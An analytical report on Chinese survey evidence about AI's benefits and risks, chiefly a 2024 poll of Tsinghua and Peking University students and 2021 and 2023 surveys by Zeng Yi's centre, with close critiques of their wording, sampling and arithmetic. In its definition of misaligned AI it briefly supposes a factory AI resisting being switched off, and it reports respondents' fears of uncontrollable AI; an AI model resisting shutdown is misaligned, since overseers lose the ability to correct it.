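# Chinese Academic and Policy Views on the Benefits and Risks of AI: What the Surveys Show

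## Who was asked, and what the questions mean

Evidence on how people in China weigh the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) against its risks comes from a handful of surveys, scientists' public statements and official documents. Most of it dates from 2021 or later. Interest in this evidence grew in the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. China and the United States probably do more than any other countries to shape the technology, so whether China's public and policymakers share that fear matters well beyond China.

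Survey findings about Chinese views on AI depend a good deal on which Chinese people responded and what they were asked, yet accounts of the subject often report what "China" thinks based on one poll.

### Five groups of people

The general public is by far the largest group. Evidence on its views of AI comes mainly from international polls that include Chinese respondents, such as a 2022 Ipsos poll.

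Only one survey is dedicated to students at elite universities. In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked nine questions of students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in the country, and reported the results in *Survey* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*. Many of these students may later hold influential posts, but the survey records the views they held as students.

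International surveys use lists of authors to find working AI researchers, meaning people who publish papers on AI or build AI systems for a living. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, a site for work that has not yet been peer reviewed. Such samples can include few Chinese respondents. Of the 3,765 people who told O’Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 8 percent, or about 300, named China. Their questionnaire was available only in English.

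Two surveys from inside China come from Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his collaborators. Zeng and Sun reported the first, from 2021, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The second, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, followed within days of the open letter. The term "researchers" describes the participants only loosely. Among Zeng and Sun's respondents, 29 percent were AI scholars or AI developers, and the largest category, at 38 percent, was "other professions".

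Influential scientists, meaning researchers who advise government, lead major institutes or hold national honours, are a much smaller group, and there is hardly any survey evidence for them. The closest is a subgroup of 63 people in the 2021 survey who held fellowships or similar honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. The remaining evidence comes from speeches, open letters and international forums. A speech is good evidence of what a scientist will argue for in public, but it doesn't reliably show how many colleagues agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew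 Yao among the association's leading figures. MIRI is a Californian organisation that itself regards advanced AI as an extinction threat.

Finally, officials are the party leaders, ministers and civil servants who write and carry out policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two waves of survey results, from 2022 and 2023. There seems to be no Chinese equivalent, so the evidence consists of laws, plans, speeches and diplomatic statements. These texts show the position an institution has settled on, but not the private doubts of the people who drafted them.

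The groups overlap slightly. For example, Zeng is an influential scientist who also led the two surveys that provide much of the evidence on researchers inside China.

### The main terms

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines. Grace and colleagues used similar wording when they asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

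*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that need not end humanity. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a survey of American adults, sets the threshold at an event with a significant negative impact on at least 10 percent of the world's population. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic by any definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

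*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. For example, a system built to maximise a factory's output might resist being switched off because a shutdown lowers output. The term does not cover deliberate misuse. If a general orders an AI system to attack a city and it obeys, the system is working as intended. A respondent who fears AI mainly as a weapon therefore has no obvious reason to choose "misaligned AI" from a list of dangers.

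The central term of the 2021 survey is *strong AI* (强人工智能), which Zeng and Sun used to cover both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can complete every task humans can and reaches the human level in all respects, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in all respects. They contrasted strong AI with specialised or "narrow" AI, which does one type of task and cannot extend its ability to others by itself. The questions about strong AI therefore concerned machines that did not exist in 2021, and respondents' answers depended on whether they imagined AI that matches humans or surpasses them.

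*Frontier AI* (前沿人工智能) means the most capable AI systems. Corvino and Li wanted a Chinese term for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They found that a literal translation would not work, so they chose "frontier AI" as a more common phrase with a similar meaning. But a student who read "frontier AI" in April 2024 could reasonably have pictured the best chatbots of that month rather than a far more powerful successor.

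### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose a hospital doctor in Shanghai fills in a questionnaire. Asked whether AI will do more good than harm, she ticks yes, because she expects it to catch far more tumours than it misses. She also ticks yes when asked whether AI could threaten the human race, because she thinks there is perhaps one chance in fifty that a future system escapes human control, and she considers that enough to call a threat. Asked which AI risk worries her most, she chooses leaks of patient records, because she has seen one happen. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, she chooses nuclear war, to which she gives one chance in twenty.

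Her four answers are consistent, but a newspaper could make her look like an optimist by printing only the first, or an alarmist by printing only the second.

Corvino and Li asked their students versions of all four questions: whether they agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society", how worried they were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race", which AI risks concerned them most, and what they thought were the most likely causes of human extinction.

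A person can consistently answer "yes" to both of the first two questions, because the benefit question concerns the overall balance they expect, while the threat question concerns one outcome that may be unlikely. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, used separate sets of four items for the benefits and risks of AI because the two need not be opposite ends of a single scale. Respondents could agree both that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats (a benefit item) and that unchecked AI development could pose such threats (a risk item). O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, that called people who see both high risks and high benefits "ambivalent", a separate category from "indifferent".

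The meaning of the threat question also depends on its wording. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses existential risks to humans, and someone who thinks strong AI is a century away can say yes without being worried. The students answered a question about worry that gave no time frame. Rethink Priorities, an American research group whose questionnaire was the closest model for Corvino and Li's, asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within set periods such as 10 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues asked for a probability, and someone who answers 5 percent might have chosen either "worried" or "not worried" on a scale of concern.

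Ranking questions give still less information about probability. Respondents who rank AI last among five causes of extinction think the other four are more likely, but they could consider all five likely or all five remote. When asked which AI risk worries them most, respondents may also consider how soon the harm might come, whom it would affect, and whether anyone can do something about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some idea of how rankings by concern and by severity can differ. It reports on a Delphi study, which polls a panel of experts in repeated rounds. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among 24 risks when the 272 experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity rating. Part of the gap may arise because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the whole list.

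O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Because the question asks for only one worry, a researcher who worries most about cybercrime and almost as much about extinction may not mention extinction at all. The same survey also asked respondents to tick the harms that applied from a list, and results from the two formats are not interchangeable.

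### Samples and counts

In a random sample, every member of a defined population has a known chance of selection, so a researcher can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the figure for the whole population. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who chose to answer. The people it leaves out may think differently, and adding more volunteers does not correct for that.

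A survey that invites people at random can still end up with a non-random sample if most of them don't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors, but call their approach "purposive, convenience sampling". They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6 percent matches the number of people who began the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues had a higher response rate, 15 percent. They offered participants $50 and kept the description of the survey vague, so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would be no more or less likely to take part.

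The results of a ranking question also depend on how the lists are combined. A first-choice count is the number of people who put an item first, while an aggregate ranking gives each item points for its place on every list. If four people out of ten put extinction first and the other six put it last, behind surveillance and misinformation, extinction can have the most first choices but the fewest points.

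### Why Chinese data are scarce

Part of the explanation is legal. The National Bureau of Statistics' *涉外调查管理办法* (2004), the measures on foreign-related surveys, places special controls on any social survey that a foreign organisation or individual commissions, pays for or takes part in, or whose data or results are supplied to one. The institution that runs the survey needs a licence, and each project needs approval. The bureau's *行政许可事项实施规范*, which sets out the permit procedure, has separate tracks for surveys within one province and surveys across several, and requires a fresh decision even for a change to an approved cross-province project. *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), from the CECC, a US government commission on China, reports that officials said the controls were meant to protect national interests and security, including state secrets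 and social stability.

Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) states that Pew, like other non-Chinese organisations, is not allowed to conduct surveys in China. This cannot be a complete account, since the American research institute NORC took on a survey of Chinese opinion for two US organisations. Even so, NORC's *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country’s Global Role* (2025) calls recent, trustworthy insights into what ordinary Chinese people think about current affairs "virtually nonexistent".

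Cost and politics also limit who is surveyed. The best surveys are face-to-face, nationwide and random, according to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025). They flourished in the 2000s, when Chinese and Western universities worked together with substantial government buy-in. Over the past ten years such collaboration has become harder, and scholars have turned to online panels of people who sign up, usually for money. These panels lean towards the young, the urban and the educated, and often contain too many Communist Party members. Weighting can correct for some of this, but not for groups that are missing altogether. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, has never seen a survey with an adequate sample of Tibetans or Uyghurs. Researchers also have to consider whether respondents censored themselves, giving answers that seemed safe or approved instead of their own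 views.

On AI the record is thinner still. An early attempt, Tsinghua CISS's *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020), came from a security studies centre at Tsinghua and was a preliminary report. Four years later Corvino and Li still described publicly accessible survey data on Chinese attitudes to AI as rare. Five surveys supply most of the figures on students and researchers:

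| Study | When people answered | Respondents | Who they were | How the authors reached them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | 18 May to 14 July 2021 | 1,032 | AI scholars and developers (29 percent), other scientists, people in other professions | Public link, sharing on WeChat, invitations to 63 experts through scientific bodies |
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | Up to 4 April 2023 | 566 | People in AI and other fields, from most provinces of China | Anonymous online questionnaire |
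| Grace and colleagues | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at six leading AI venues, worldwide | Email with a private link and a $50 reward |
| Corvino and Li | From 18 to 20 April 2024 | 1,028 | Students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, about half from each | "Treehole" forums open only to current students; payment of 3 to 20 yuan |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260 | Authors of AI preprints, worldwide | Email in English, no payment |

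## The 2024 survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students

Corvino and Li ran their survey while both were at Peking University. Corvino had earlier worked on AI governance under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. Li was a master's student in philosophy and had interned at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Both knew the argument that AI might cause human extinction, so they are unlikely to have worded their questions to make it look foolish.

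### How they reached the students

Corvino and Li collected 1,028 valid responses, 510 from one university and 518 from the other, over three days through Treehole (树洞), a students-only platform that each university runs separately. Respondents received a randomly assigned payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. Corvino and Li also asked respondents to name their university, and used IP addresses, which give a rough location for an internet connection, to discard answers from outside the two universities. They say these measures kept out bots and repeat answers from the same account.

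The checks give good reason to believe that real students answered, but they don't show that the respondents were typical of students at the two universities. To take part, a student had to use Treehole, notice the survey within three days and be willing to answer it for a few yuan. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a figure near 50 percent, so reporting a result like 17.32 percent to two decimal places overstates its precision.

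Corvino and Li compared their respondents with the wider student body only on gender. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, so before the survey they used departmental announcements, blog posts and other websites to estimate that about 60 percent of students were men. Among the respondents, 59.73 percent were men, and Corvino and Li took the close match as a reason not to weight the answers.

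Weighting the results by gender would have changed them little. 82.9 percent of men and 75.8 percent of women agreed that AI will do more good than harm. If the universities' students were half men and half women, the overall figure would fall only from 80 to 79 percent. Field of study and prior interest in AI might matter more, but the article has no comparable check for either.

### What the students answered

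Seven of the nine questions called for a single answer. Corvino and Li grouped the replies as agreement, disagreement, and neutral or uncertain, even when the question did not ask whether respondents agreed. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100.

| Question (shortened) | Agree, support or worried (%) | Neutral or uncertain (%) | Disagree, oppose or not worried (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months | 35.16 | 21 | 43.29 |
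| 2. AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.46 | 7.49 |
| 3. Worry in daily life about AI's effects | 31.2 | 20.13 | 49.12 |
| 4. The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 8.65 | 6.03 |
| 5. AI development will be safe without US–China cooperation | 25.68 | 13.62 | 60.7 |
| 7. AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32 | 18.97 | 63.71 |
| 8. AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.51 | 32.59 |

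The 80 percent who expect more good than harm are a large majority, though the question format may have raised the figure slightly. Students responded to a single favourable statement, and people have some tendency to agree with the statements in a questionnaire. They also had no option to say that good and harm would balance. Monmouth University (2023) gave Americans that option in a telephone poll in January 2023, and 46 percent chose it. A student who expected a balance could have ticked either "neutral" or "disagree", so the 7.49 percent who disagreed may include some who did not expect AI to be harmful overall.

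Support for government regulation was even higher, at 85.3 percent. The question did not specify the kind of regulation, and it did not name an agency because the American agencies in earlier polls have no exact Chinese counterparts. Students who wanted safety tests for powerful models could agree, as could those who wanted tighter control of what chatbots write about politics. The result therefore shows broad acceptance of a state role in AI, but not which rules the students wanted.

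Most of the students who agreed that AI will do more good than harm must also have agreed that the government should regulate it. If 20 percent did not agree with the first statement and about 15 percent did not agree with the second, at most about 35 percent did not agree with one or both. Assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least about 65 percent agreed with both.

Corvino and Li consider this combination distinctive, because in other countries optimism about AI tends to go with wanting less regulation. But the totals can't show whether Chinese students depart from that pattern, because they don't show whether the optimistic students favoured regulation less often than the pessimistic ones. They could well have done so, since 85 percent support overall leaves room for a gap between the two groups even with a large majority in both.

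More students opposed a pause than supported one, by 43 percent to 35 percent, and about a fifth took neither side. The Future of Life Institute's open letter inspired the question, but the letter was a year old by then and no longer fresh in students' minds. Fear that China alone would have to stop is not a good explanation for the opposition, because the question specified a worldwide pause.

Concern about extinction cannot explain most of the support for a pause either. Only 17.32 percent of students were in the group worried about the threat to the human race. Even if all of them supported a pause, they would make up slightly less than half of its supporters. The rest must have had other reasons, perhaps concern about surveillance or misinformation, or a general feeling that the technology is moving too fast.

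Students expressed their clearest view on foreign policy in Question 5, where about 61 percent rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The English wording is slightly ambiguous, because a person who thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also reject it. The Chinese wording is plainer and is about whether the safe development of AI requires cooperation between the two countries. Neither version measured whether students expected the cooperation to happen, or what they thought China should give up to get it.

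Half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Tsinghua students were less likely to think so than Peking University students, although Tsinghua is more science-oriented and its students reported greater familiarity with AI. Corvino and Li did not test what caused the difference.

Many of the students who expect AI to surpass humans were not worried. Even if all of the 17.32 percent who were worried about the human race belonged to the half who expect superior machines, about 33 percent of the whole sample, or two thirds of that half, would expect such machines and not have said they were worried. These views are consistent, because seeing a machine that is cleverer than people as a threat also requires believing that its aims might conflict with theirs and that they might be unable to stop it. The survey had no questions on either belief, so it can't show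 where the unworried students disagree with people who fear extinction.

### Where existential risk ranked

The remaining two questions called for rankings, and existential risk did much better in one than in the other.

For Question 6, students ranked five possible causes of human extinction by likelihood. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, with both the fewest first choices and the lowest aggregate score.

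Students also had strong alternatives to misaligned AI. All four of the other causes had already done harm on a large scale, which misaligned AI had not, and the natural-disaster option covered both asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. Because the options overlap, a student who imagined an AI system starting a nuclear war, or helping someone design a virus, could reasonably have put nuclear war or pandemics at the top.

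For Question 9, students ranked seven risks of AI by how much each concerned them. Corvino and Li give the result both ways:

| Place | By first choices | By aggregate ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surveillance or loss of privacy (26.64 percent) | Surveillance or loss of privacy |
| 2 | Existential risk | Misinformation |
| 3 | Misinformation | Existential risk |
| 4 | Wealth inequality | Increased political tension |
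| 5 | Increased political tension | Wealth inequality |
| 6 | Bias, for example by race, age or gender | Bias |
| 7 | Welfare of AI entities | Welfare of AI entities |

Surveillance ranked first on both counts, and existential risk ranked second or third. Surveillance took 26.64 percent of first choices, which leaves about 73 percent for the other six items. Existential risk had the largest share of those six, so its share must have been at least a sixth of 73 percent. The table therefore implies that at least roughly 12 percent of students considered it the most concerning risk of AI.

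The two rankings are compatible because they compare different things. Question 6 compares AI with other ways humanity might end, while Question 9 compares extinction with other harms AI might do. Similarly, an air passenger might think a plane crash is less likely to kill her this year than heart disease, cancer, a stroke or a car accident, but still rank it second among her concerns about flying, after missing her connection and ahead of lost luggage and bad food.

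Question 9 also measured concern, while Question 6 measured likelihood. "Existential risk" in Question 9 is a broader category than "misaligned AI" in Question 6 because it can include a catastrophe that someone deliberately causes with AI.

The number and choice of options in Question 9 affect its result. The seven options included no separate entry for unemployment or military use of AI. If either had been listed, some students would probably have preferred it to one of the seven, and existential risk could have ranked lower.

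### Why the two counts differ

In the survey, existential risk received more first-place votes than misinformation but a lower aggregate score. An invented example with ten ballots and three risks shows how this can happen. Each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third.

| Number of ballots | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
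| 5 | Surveillance | Misinformation | Existential risk |
| 3 | Existential risk | Surveillance | Misinformation |
| 2 | Misinformation | Surveillance | Existential risk |

By first choices, surveillance has 5, existential risk 3 and misinformation 2, so existential risk is second.

Scoring the same ten ballots by points changes the order. Surveillance gets 10 points from the five ballots that put it first, 3 from the next three and 2 from the last two, for a total of 15. Misinformation gets 5 points from the first five ballots, none from the next three and 4 from the last two, for a total of 9. Existential risk comes last, with 6 points from the three ballots that put it first and none from the others.

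In this example, a few voters rank existential risk first and everyone else ranks it last. Fewer voters rank misinformation first, but half rank it second. The students' answers must have followed a milder version of this pattern. Existential risk received more first choices than misinformation but a lower total score, so it must have earned fewer points from the lower places on students' lists.

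The order also depends on how many points each place is worth. If a first place in the example were worth 6 points instead of 2, with the other places unchanged, existential risk would have 18 points and misinformation 17, and existential risk would be second again. Corvino and Li say only that they aggregated ordinal rankings, so the gap between second and third place in their aggregate may depend partly on a scoring rule that readers can't check.

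In the survey's results on existential risk, "ranked lowest" applies only to misaligned AI in Question 6, where students had five causes to choose from. The article's summary overstates this result when it says that AI ranks "lowest among all possible existential threats to humanity". Among the risks of AI, students ranked the welfare of AI entities lowest, meaning possible harm to the systems themselves, and not existential risk.

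### Faults in the wording and the reporting

The weakest part of the survey is the treatment of Questions 7 and 8. Question 7 was about how worried students were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but Corvino and Li report the answers as whether students agreed that an extinction-level threat was possible. A student can consider the threat possible without worrying about it, so it is safer to read the result as a measure of worry alone.

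Even as a measure of worry, the question is hard to interpret. The student survey was most closely based on a Rethink Priorities poll, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). Elsey and Moss discuss a similar question about concern over the end of the human race, which respondents might take to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they actually feel. They therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. The polling company YouGov had done the same in April 2023. Among nine possible causes of extinction, AI ranked fifth by how concerned Americans were but seventh by how likely they thought it was.

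Question 7 is much closer to a Monmouth University question than to the YouGov question that Corvino and Li say it closely follows. Monmouth also asked about worry, with four levels to choose from, but it specified a threat to "the existence of the human race". The English text of the student survey leaves out the word "existence", so a student could have been thinking of serious harm short of extinction. The article compares the students' worry with YouGov's figures for how likely Americans think extinction is. A difference between those numbers could come from the countries or simply from the questions.

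Question 8 has a similar fault. It was about how likely students thought AI was to become more intelligent than humans, but the results again appear as agreement and disagreement. Corvino and Li conclude that their students were more sceptical than the Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll, 67 percent of whom expected AI to surpass people. The 67 percent in Elsey and Moss includes everyone who answered "moderately likely", which appears to be the middle of the scale. The students' figure of 50 percent leaves out the middle group, "neutral or uncertain", and would be 67.5 percent with that group included. The two middle answers may not mean the same thing, so the match may be a coincidence, but the apparent gap is not good evidence that the students were more sceptical.

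Question 3, on worry in daily life, has a smaller problem. Corvino and Li count 49 percent of the students as not worried, but describe that group as "somewhat or not at all worried". In ordinary English, somewhat worried people are worried, and Monmouth counted them that way. "Somewhat" may be a loose translation of a mild answer such as "a little". If it isn't, fewer than 49 percent were unworried. Corvino and Li also attribute the lack of daily worry to the students' optimism about AI, which is plausible, but they don't report whether the optimistic students worried less.

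Translating "transformative AI" as "frontier AI" probably distorted the answers less than one might expect. Corvino and Li say they framed each question so that a respondent would give the same answer in Chinese or English, and none of the nine questions contains "transformative AI" in the English text. If "frontier AI" led some students to think only of current chatbots, it would have made their answers more optimistic.

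Finally, the summary on the article's web page misprints two figures, making majority views look like minority ones. It states that "31 percent" of students want the government to regulate AI and that "7 percent" think AI will not be safe without US–China cooperation. The digits before the decimal point are missing. The body of the same page has 85.3 and 60.7 percent, and the summary in the PDF of the whole issue, China Brief (2024), has 85.31 and 60.7.

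The article is also inconsistent about which university had 510 respondents and which had 518. Tsinghua has the smaller number in the summary but the larger one according to the percentages in the note on method. The numbers differ by only eight, and the inconsistency doesn't affect the combined results.

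## Two surveys of Chinese researchers and professionals

Corvino and Li drew part of their student questionnaire from the work of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation that Zeng Yi runs. In one of the centre's two surveys of researchers and other professionals, from 2021, 68 percent of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans. This seems to conflict with the 2024 student survey, in which only 17 percent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

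### The 2021 survey on strong AI

Zeng and Sun put 13 questions online and collected anonymous answers for eight weeks. Respondents could skip any question. They discarded 17 invalid questionnaires, which left 1,032. The percentages they reported correspond to 146 AI scholars, 152 AI developers, 282 people from other natural sciences, 55 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 people from other professions.

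The results came out only in May 2023. Zeng and Sun see the early fieldwork as an advantage because few people in 2021 had followed any debate about strong AI, so the answers are closer to what respondents thought for themselves. Many respondents may also have had no settled view and been reacting to a definition they had just read.

Recruitment may have favoured people who already took strong AI seriously. Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, joined the early discussions and helped Zeng and Sun reach the scientific bodies that invited experts. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang had written about machines that might surpass the human brain as early as 2015. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence and later signed the open letter calling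 for a pause. A questionnaire that spreads through the contacts of people like Huang will probably reach others with similar interests. This could raise both the share of respondents who think strong AI is achievable and the share who see a danger in it, though the size of the effect is unknown.

The main results were as follows. The last column gives the numbers of people that fit the percentages for the respondents with academic honours.

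| Statement | All respondents (%) | Respondents with honours (%) | People with honours who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | over 76 (AI scholars and developers) | 80.65 | 50 of 62 |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13 | 79.03 | 49 of 62 |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41 | 72.13 | 44 of 61 |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.99 | 69.35 | 43 of 62 |
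| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 68.51 | 75.81 | 47 of 62 |

Zeng and Sun swap the two overall figures on coexistence in another part of their report, but the figures are so close that the swap makes no difference.

AI specialists and people in other professions gave much the same answers about whether strong AI is achievable. Zeng and Sun note that Oren Etzioni found a similar share, 75 percent, when he asked 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence in 2016. Some of the Chinese doubters thought machines could never have consciousness or emotions, or that the human brain was too complex to imitate. Others cited risk, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons people might not allow strong AI. The question therefore probably measured views on whether strong AI should be built as well as whether it can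 be.

More surprisingly, most respondents wanted strong AI (77.13 percent), and most also called it an existential risk (68.41 percent). These shares add up to 145.54 percent, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least about 46 percent of the sample held both views, or about two thirds of those who saw an existential risk.

The same calculation for coexistence shows that at least 37 percent of respondents said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans. Many respondents therefore probably took "poses an existential risk" to mean that a disaster was possible, not that they expected one.

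Respondents also described the risks of strong AI in their own words. They most often wrote that it could be uncontrollable, and some wrote that it could destroy humanity. Many mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor, and some feared that machines would rule or enslave people.

The students, by contrast, ranked surveillance as the top risk. This difference is weak evidence that the two groups have different priorities, because the surveys asked different questions. The students ranked the risks of AI in general, and a government can watch its citizens with narrow AI that already exists. A question about the risks of *strong* AI naturally makes people think of loss of control.

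The survey included a matching question, "What are the benefits of Strong AI?" About 73 percent of the sample named some, 4 percent saw none, were unsure or thought the harms were greater, and 23 percent left it blank. The most common answers were higher productivity and relief from repetitive or mental work. People who thought the harms were greater could still answer by listing benefits, so the 73 percent is not comparable with the 80 percent of students who expected AI to do more good than harm.

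People in AI were less convinced that it posed an existential risk than people in other fields, so the share of them who saw such a risk must have been below 68 percent. They may have known more about the technology's limits, but their careers also depended on it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, but the group was small, with 35 of 55 people (63.64 percent) in favor.

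### The respondents with honours

Of the 63 people with academic honours, 72 percent saw an existential risk, compared with 68 percent of the whole sample. In a group this small, a four-point difference is weak evidence that China's leading AI scientists worry more than their colleagues do.

The data don't support that claim. The 72.13 percent figure is 44 out of 61 people, which suggests that two of the 63 did not answer this question. If two fewer people had said yes, the share would have been 68.85 percent, almost exactly the figure for the whole sample.

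A confidence interval shows the same thing more formally. For a random sample, the standard error of a share is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of answers. Here that is the square root of 0.7213 × 0.2787 / 61, or about 0.057. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 61 to 83 percent. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 60 to 82 percent. Both intervals contain 68 percent well within their limits.

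Even this is generous to the survey, because the formula assumes random selection and Zeng and Sun relied on invitations through four organisations.

Chance could also easily explain why the honoured group's answer on whether humans are willing to coexist with strong AI was above the average. The group's 75.81 percent is 47 people out of 62, with an interval of roughly 64 to 85 percent, so Zeng and Sun read too much into the gap when they call the group's answer "clearly higher".

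The view that strong AI poses an existential risk was common among the scientists with professional standing in this subgroup. Their reasons included the lack of any trustworthy guarantee of safety, competition with humans for resources, and humans' inability to constrain such machines. These are close to the standard arguments about misaligned AI, and respondents wrote them in 2021, well before the public warnings of 2023. In the same survey, 49 of 62 respondents wanted strong AI developed.

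### What the figure for 2120 means

Corvino and Li misread the 2021 survey when they state that around 90 percent of respondents believed strong AI "would only appear" after 2120. If that figure were correct, it would largely explain why people might acknowledge an existential risk but not worry about it, since nearly all of them would have placed the danger a century away.

The survey asked when respondents expected strong AI and offered a series of dates, ending with "after 2120". Zeng and Sun added up everyone who chose any of these dates, including "after 2120", and got 89.08 percent. The remaining 11 percent or so thought strong AI would never come or gave no date.

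Suppose 100 employees are asked when they expect to retire. Thirty choose "at 60", 35 choose "at 65", 24 choose "after 70" and 11 choose "never". The first three groups add up to 89 people, but only 24 of them expect to retire after 70.

Another result in the survey rules out the mistaken reading that 89 percent of respondents chose "after 2120". The most popular answer was 2050, and "after 2120" came second. The two answers together can't exceed 89 percent, so fewer than 45 percent of respondents can have chosen "after 2120".

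The confusion starts with Zeng and Sun's summary, where they write that around 90 percent of participants believe "after 2120" would be "even more promising". The detailed section of their report is clearer and includes the sum.

Zeng and Sun also conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere. They compare their 89 percent with a 2018 survey by Toby Walsh in which, as they describe it, 90 percent of AI scholars put the date around 2109. But "after 2120" has no end point, and a respondent who chose it might have meant 2125 or 3000, so the survey doesn't give a year by which 89 percent of the Chinese sample expected strong AI. The popularity of "after 2120" is consistent with later expectations in China but can't show how much later they were.

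Among AI scholars and developers, 87.88 percent chose a date for strong AI, although apparently closer to three quarters thought it was achievable. Some respondents therefore seem to have given a date for something they did not really expect to happen. They may have chosen a late one, such as "after 2120," to express their doubt.

These forecasts are now old. The survey asked the respondents with honours which animal's level of intelligence autonomous AI could reach by 2030, defining "autonomous" as adapting to challenges in its environment. Seventeen of the 62 thought no such AI would exist by then, 13 expected the level of a fruit fly at most, 10 expected the level of a rat, and only three chose humans.

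Five years later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance* that artificial general intelligence would very likely arrive within 5 to 10 years. According to Logogram, Huang's forecasts had stayed near 2045 from 2015 until 2024. A joint statement by four scientists can't show how far the wider field has moved, but two of the four helped carry out the 2021 survey and have now endorsed a much earlier date than most of its respondents with honours seem to have expected.

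### The April 2023 survey on a pause

The centre's other survey, run with the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, covered the AI systems of the time. Respondents had had only days to think about the open letter, but 92 percent had heard of "giant AI models" before the survey, and 85 percent had used products built on them at least occasionally.

The question about the pause gave the following results. The numbers of people follow from the percentages and the total of 566.

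| Answer | Percent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39 | 155 |
| Pause all research on large AI models for six months | 5.65 | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57 | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51 | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88 | 39 |

In total, 33 percent of respondents supported one kind of pause or the other, just 14 more people than opposed a pause outright. One could report that Chinese respondents favoured a pause or that they rejected one, depending on how one counts the 167 people who thought a pause wouldn't work.

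That answer doesn't belong on the same scale as the others. A researcher could give it because they wanted every laboratory to stop but were certain that none would, or because they thought the idea foolish. Respondents who doubted the pause wrote that a true halt was impossible, and some called the letter a show. The survey did not ask these 167 people whether they would want a pause that worked, so their answers can't be counted as support for one or opposition to it.

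The students surveyed a year later did not have that option. Among them, 35 percent supported a pause, close to the 33 percent in 2023. A larger share opposed one, which may be partly because students who thought a pause would be futile had no other answer to choose. The samples are too different for the two surveys to show a trend.

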